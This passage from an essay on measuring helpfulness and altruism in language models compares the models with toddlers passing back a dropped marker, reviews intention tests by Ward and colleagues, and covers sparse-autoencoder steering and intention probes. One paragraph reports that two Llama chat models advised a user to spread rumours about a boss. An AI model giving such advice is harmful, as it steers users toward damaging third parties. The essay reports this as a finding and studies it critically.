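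The praise toddlers receive at home poses the same difficulty. Past approval may explain how a child or a model came to help, but it doesn't show what either now responds to when helping. A child praised for helping may come to care about the people she helps. A model may have learned from ratings to respond to people's needs, or only to sound helpful.

Pupil dilation has no direct counterpart either. Researchers can record a model's internal activity, but they have to establish for each model they test whether any of it corresponds to arousal or relief. However, the finding that another person's help also settles the child suggests a test that works in text.

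### When somebody else is already helping

The test removes the need and checks whether the offer disappears. It resembles a definition of intention from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024), which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) adapted for language models. The researcher changes the prompt so that a possible outcome will happen whatever the model does, then collects a new reply. By this definition, the model intended to bring about the outcome if guaranteeing it changes the meaning of the reply.

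Their example is a user who reports having a heart attack. GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If the user says that one is already on its way and GPT-4 recommends aspirin instead, it intended to get the user to call an ambulance. In the marker scene, *o* is Tom getting his marker back. These constructed endings follow a text in which the marker slips, lands beside the model, and Tom reaches for it but can't get it:

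| Ending | Tom's situation | Can the model still pass him the marker? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll get my bag," says Anna, and she bends down for it. | He still needs the marker | Yes |
| "I'll get the marker," says Anna, and she bends down for it. | Anna is getting it for him | Yes |
| Anna picks up the marker and puts it in Tom's hand. | He has it back | No |
| Anna gives Tom an identical marker, and he goes on drawing. | He can draw without it | Yes |
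| "Never mind," says Tom, and he puts his drawing away. | He has given up the goal | Yes |

The ending in which Anna returns the marker is the least informative, because a model may stop offering only because nothing is left on the floor to pick up. The first two endings make a better comparison because they differ only in "my bag" and "the marker", and both leave the marker on the floor. If offers fall from 90% to 10% between these two endings, they depend on whether Tom is about to get the marker himself.

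The other two endings help to identify the purpose of the offers. If a model stops offering when Tom has an identical marker, it is responding to his drawing rather than to the loss of one particular object. The ending in which he gives up tests whether the model stops then too, which is how altruism is distinguished from goal slippage in children. Some adults would still pass him the marker as a courtesy, so the model's rate of offers should be compared with theirs.

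A model could also give the right answers here by following a script, because people learn not to fetch something that somebody else is already fetching. To make this less likely, the writer can have the object recovered in an unusual way. For example, Tom might start winding in a thread that ties the marker to his wrist. If the model stops offering then too, it probably hasn't just learned a rule about other helpers.

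Ward and colleagues ran a larger version of the test with multiple-choice questions. In one question, a user has a headache, and the helpful options include suggesting a painkiller or rest in a quiet room. If the model chose the painkiller, the researchers added that the user had already taken one. The model scored a point only if it then chose another helpful option. The largest Llama and Mistral models, GPT-4 and two of the Claude models scored nearly perfectly, and the smallest models did worst. Versions with further training generally did better than base versions.

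This supports the idea that the models' advice depended on what the user still needed, but a model could also score highly by not recommending whatever the prompt describes as already done, without considering the user's goal. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and was one of the models tested, a circularity the researchers acknowledge. They add that whether a high score means "intention" in any deeper sense depends on whether one accepts their behavioural definition.

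Another of their experiments shows why a model's failure to adapt needs careful interpretation. A user wanted a better job, and the only suitable one belonged to the user's boss. The model could suggest spreading rumours about the boss or talking openly about career hopes. The researchers then removed the condition that only the boss's job would do. Two Llama chat models typically suggested spreading rumours in both versions. By the definition, they didn't intend this unethical step as a means to the goal, because they chose it even when the goal didn't require it. Their advice is still worrying. The same reasoning applies to the harmless case of offering Tom a marker that Anna is already fetching. The model's offer doesn't depend on the outcome, but we can't tell from this what it does depend on.

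### Evidence from inside the models

Replies alone can't show what information a model used to produce them. Some researchers therefore look for patterns in a model's internal activity and change them to see whether its choices change too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their main task, the Dictator Game, the model receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. On average, it gave away 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was a generous decision maker, and 22.1% when told it was a selfish one.

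To compare the model's activity under the last two prompts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fairness. They selected the 2,048 features that distinguished the two prompts most strongly and consistently across eight variations in wording. Then they ran the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the group most active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features chosen at random from the rest of the set.

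The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could apply in either direction without mentioning generosity or selfishness. In a game about trusting another player with money, the model normally invested 16.4% of its funds. The adjustment raised this to 43.2% when applied towards generosity and lowered it to 2.8% when applied towards selfishness. It hardly affected the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger or smaller.

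This is good evidence that choices in several money games share some internal causes, as we would expect from a general disposition. The link to instrumental helping is less certain. The generous prompt barely raised giving above the neutral level, so the features may have more to do with acting selfishly on instruction than with ordinary generosity. The recipient also has no blocked goal and would presumably like the money in every version, so the game can't show whether the model gives more when somebody needs the money.

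Applying the adjustment to the marker scenes would help settle this. Suppose it raised offers from 80% to 95% for the dropped marker and from 10% to 40% for the thrown one. The model would offer help more often but be no better at distinguishing when help is needed, and its *d*′ would fall slightly, from 2.12 to 1.90. If only the offers for the dropped marker rose, the features would be more closely related to need.

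Yu and colleagues studied something closer to the difference between a drop and a throw. They looked inside five small open models for several factors that affect blame, including intention, which they define as whether someone acted deliberately. They trained probes, simple statistical tools like the one Wu and Shi used, to recover each factor from a model's activity just before it gave its judgement. For the controlled stories, they trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth. In the three larger models, the probes for intention approached 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

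They also tested whether the probes were just picking up vocabulary. In the same three models, the probes did better across most layers than a method that used only the story's word frequencies. When the researchers changed the model's activity in the direction the probe had learned for intention, judgements of responsibility and blame shifted as psychological theory predicts. This happened in all five models when they made the change 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. So the models had information about whether an act was deliberate that could influence their answers.

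In a marker study, such a probe could supplement the comprehension check. It would read the model's activity during the reply, without asking a question that might prompt the model to reconsider the scene. If the activity indicates a deliberate throw but the model still offers to return the marker, misreading becomes a less likely explanation and politeness or habit a more likely one. Researchers could also change the activity so that it represents the throw as an accident, which would show whether this information affects the offer.

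Even so, the researcher would have to train a probe for need on scenes that separate accidents from unmet goals, such as the one in which the dried-up marker falls into the bin where Tom wanted it. The researcher could then test the probe on the endings with Anna, where the signal should weaken as soon as she bends down for the marker. That could show that the model's offers depend on Tom's need, but not that the model is concerned for him, because a goal-slippage mechanism or a well-trained habit could use the same signal. Both methods require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can use them on open models such as Llama and Qwen but not on most commercial assistants.
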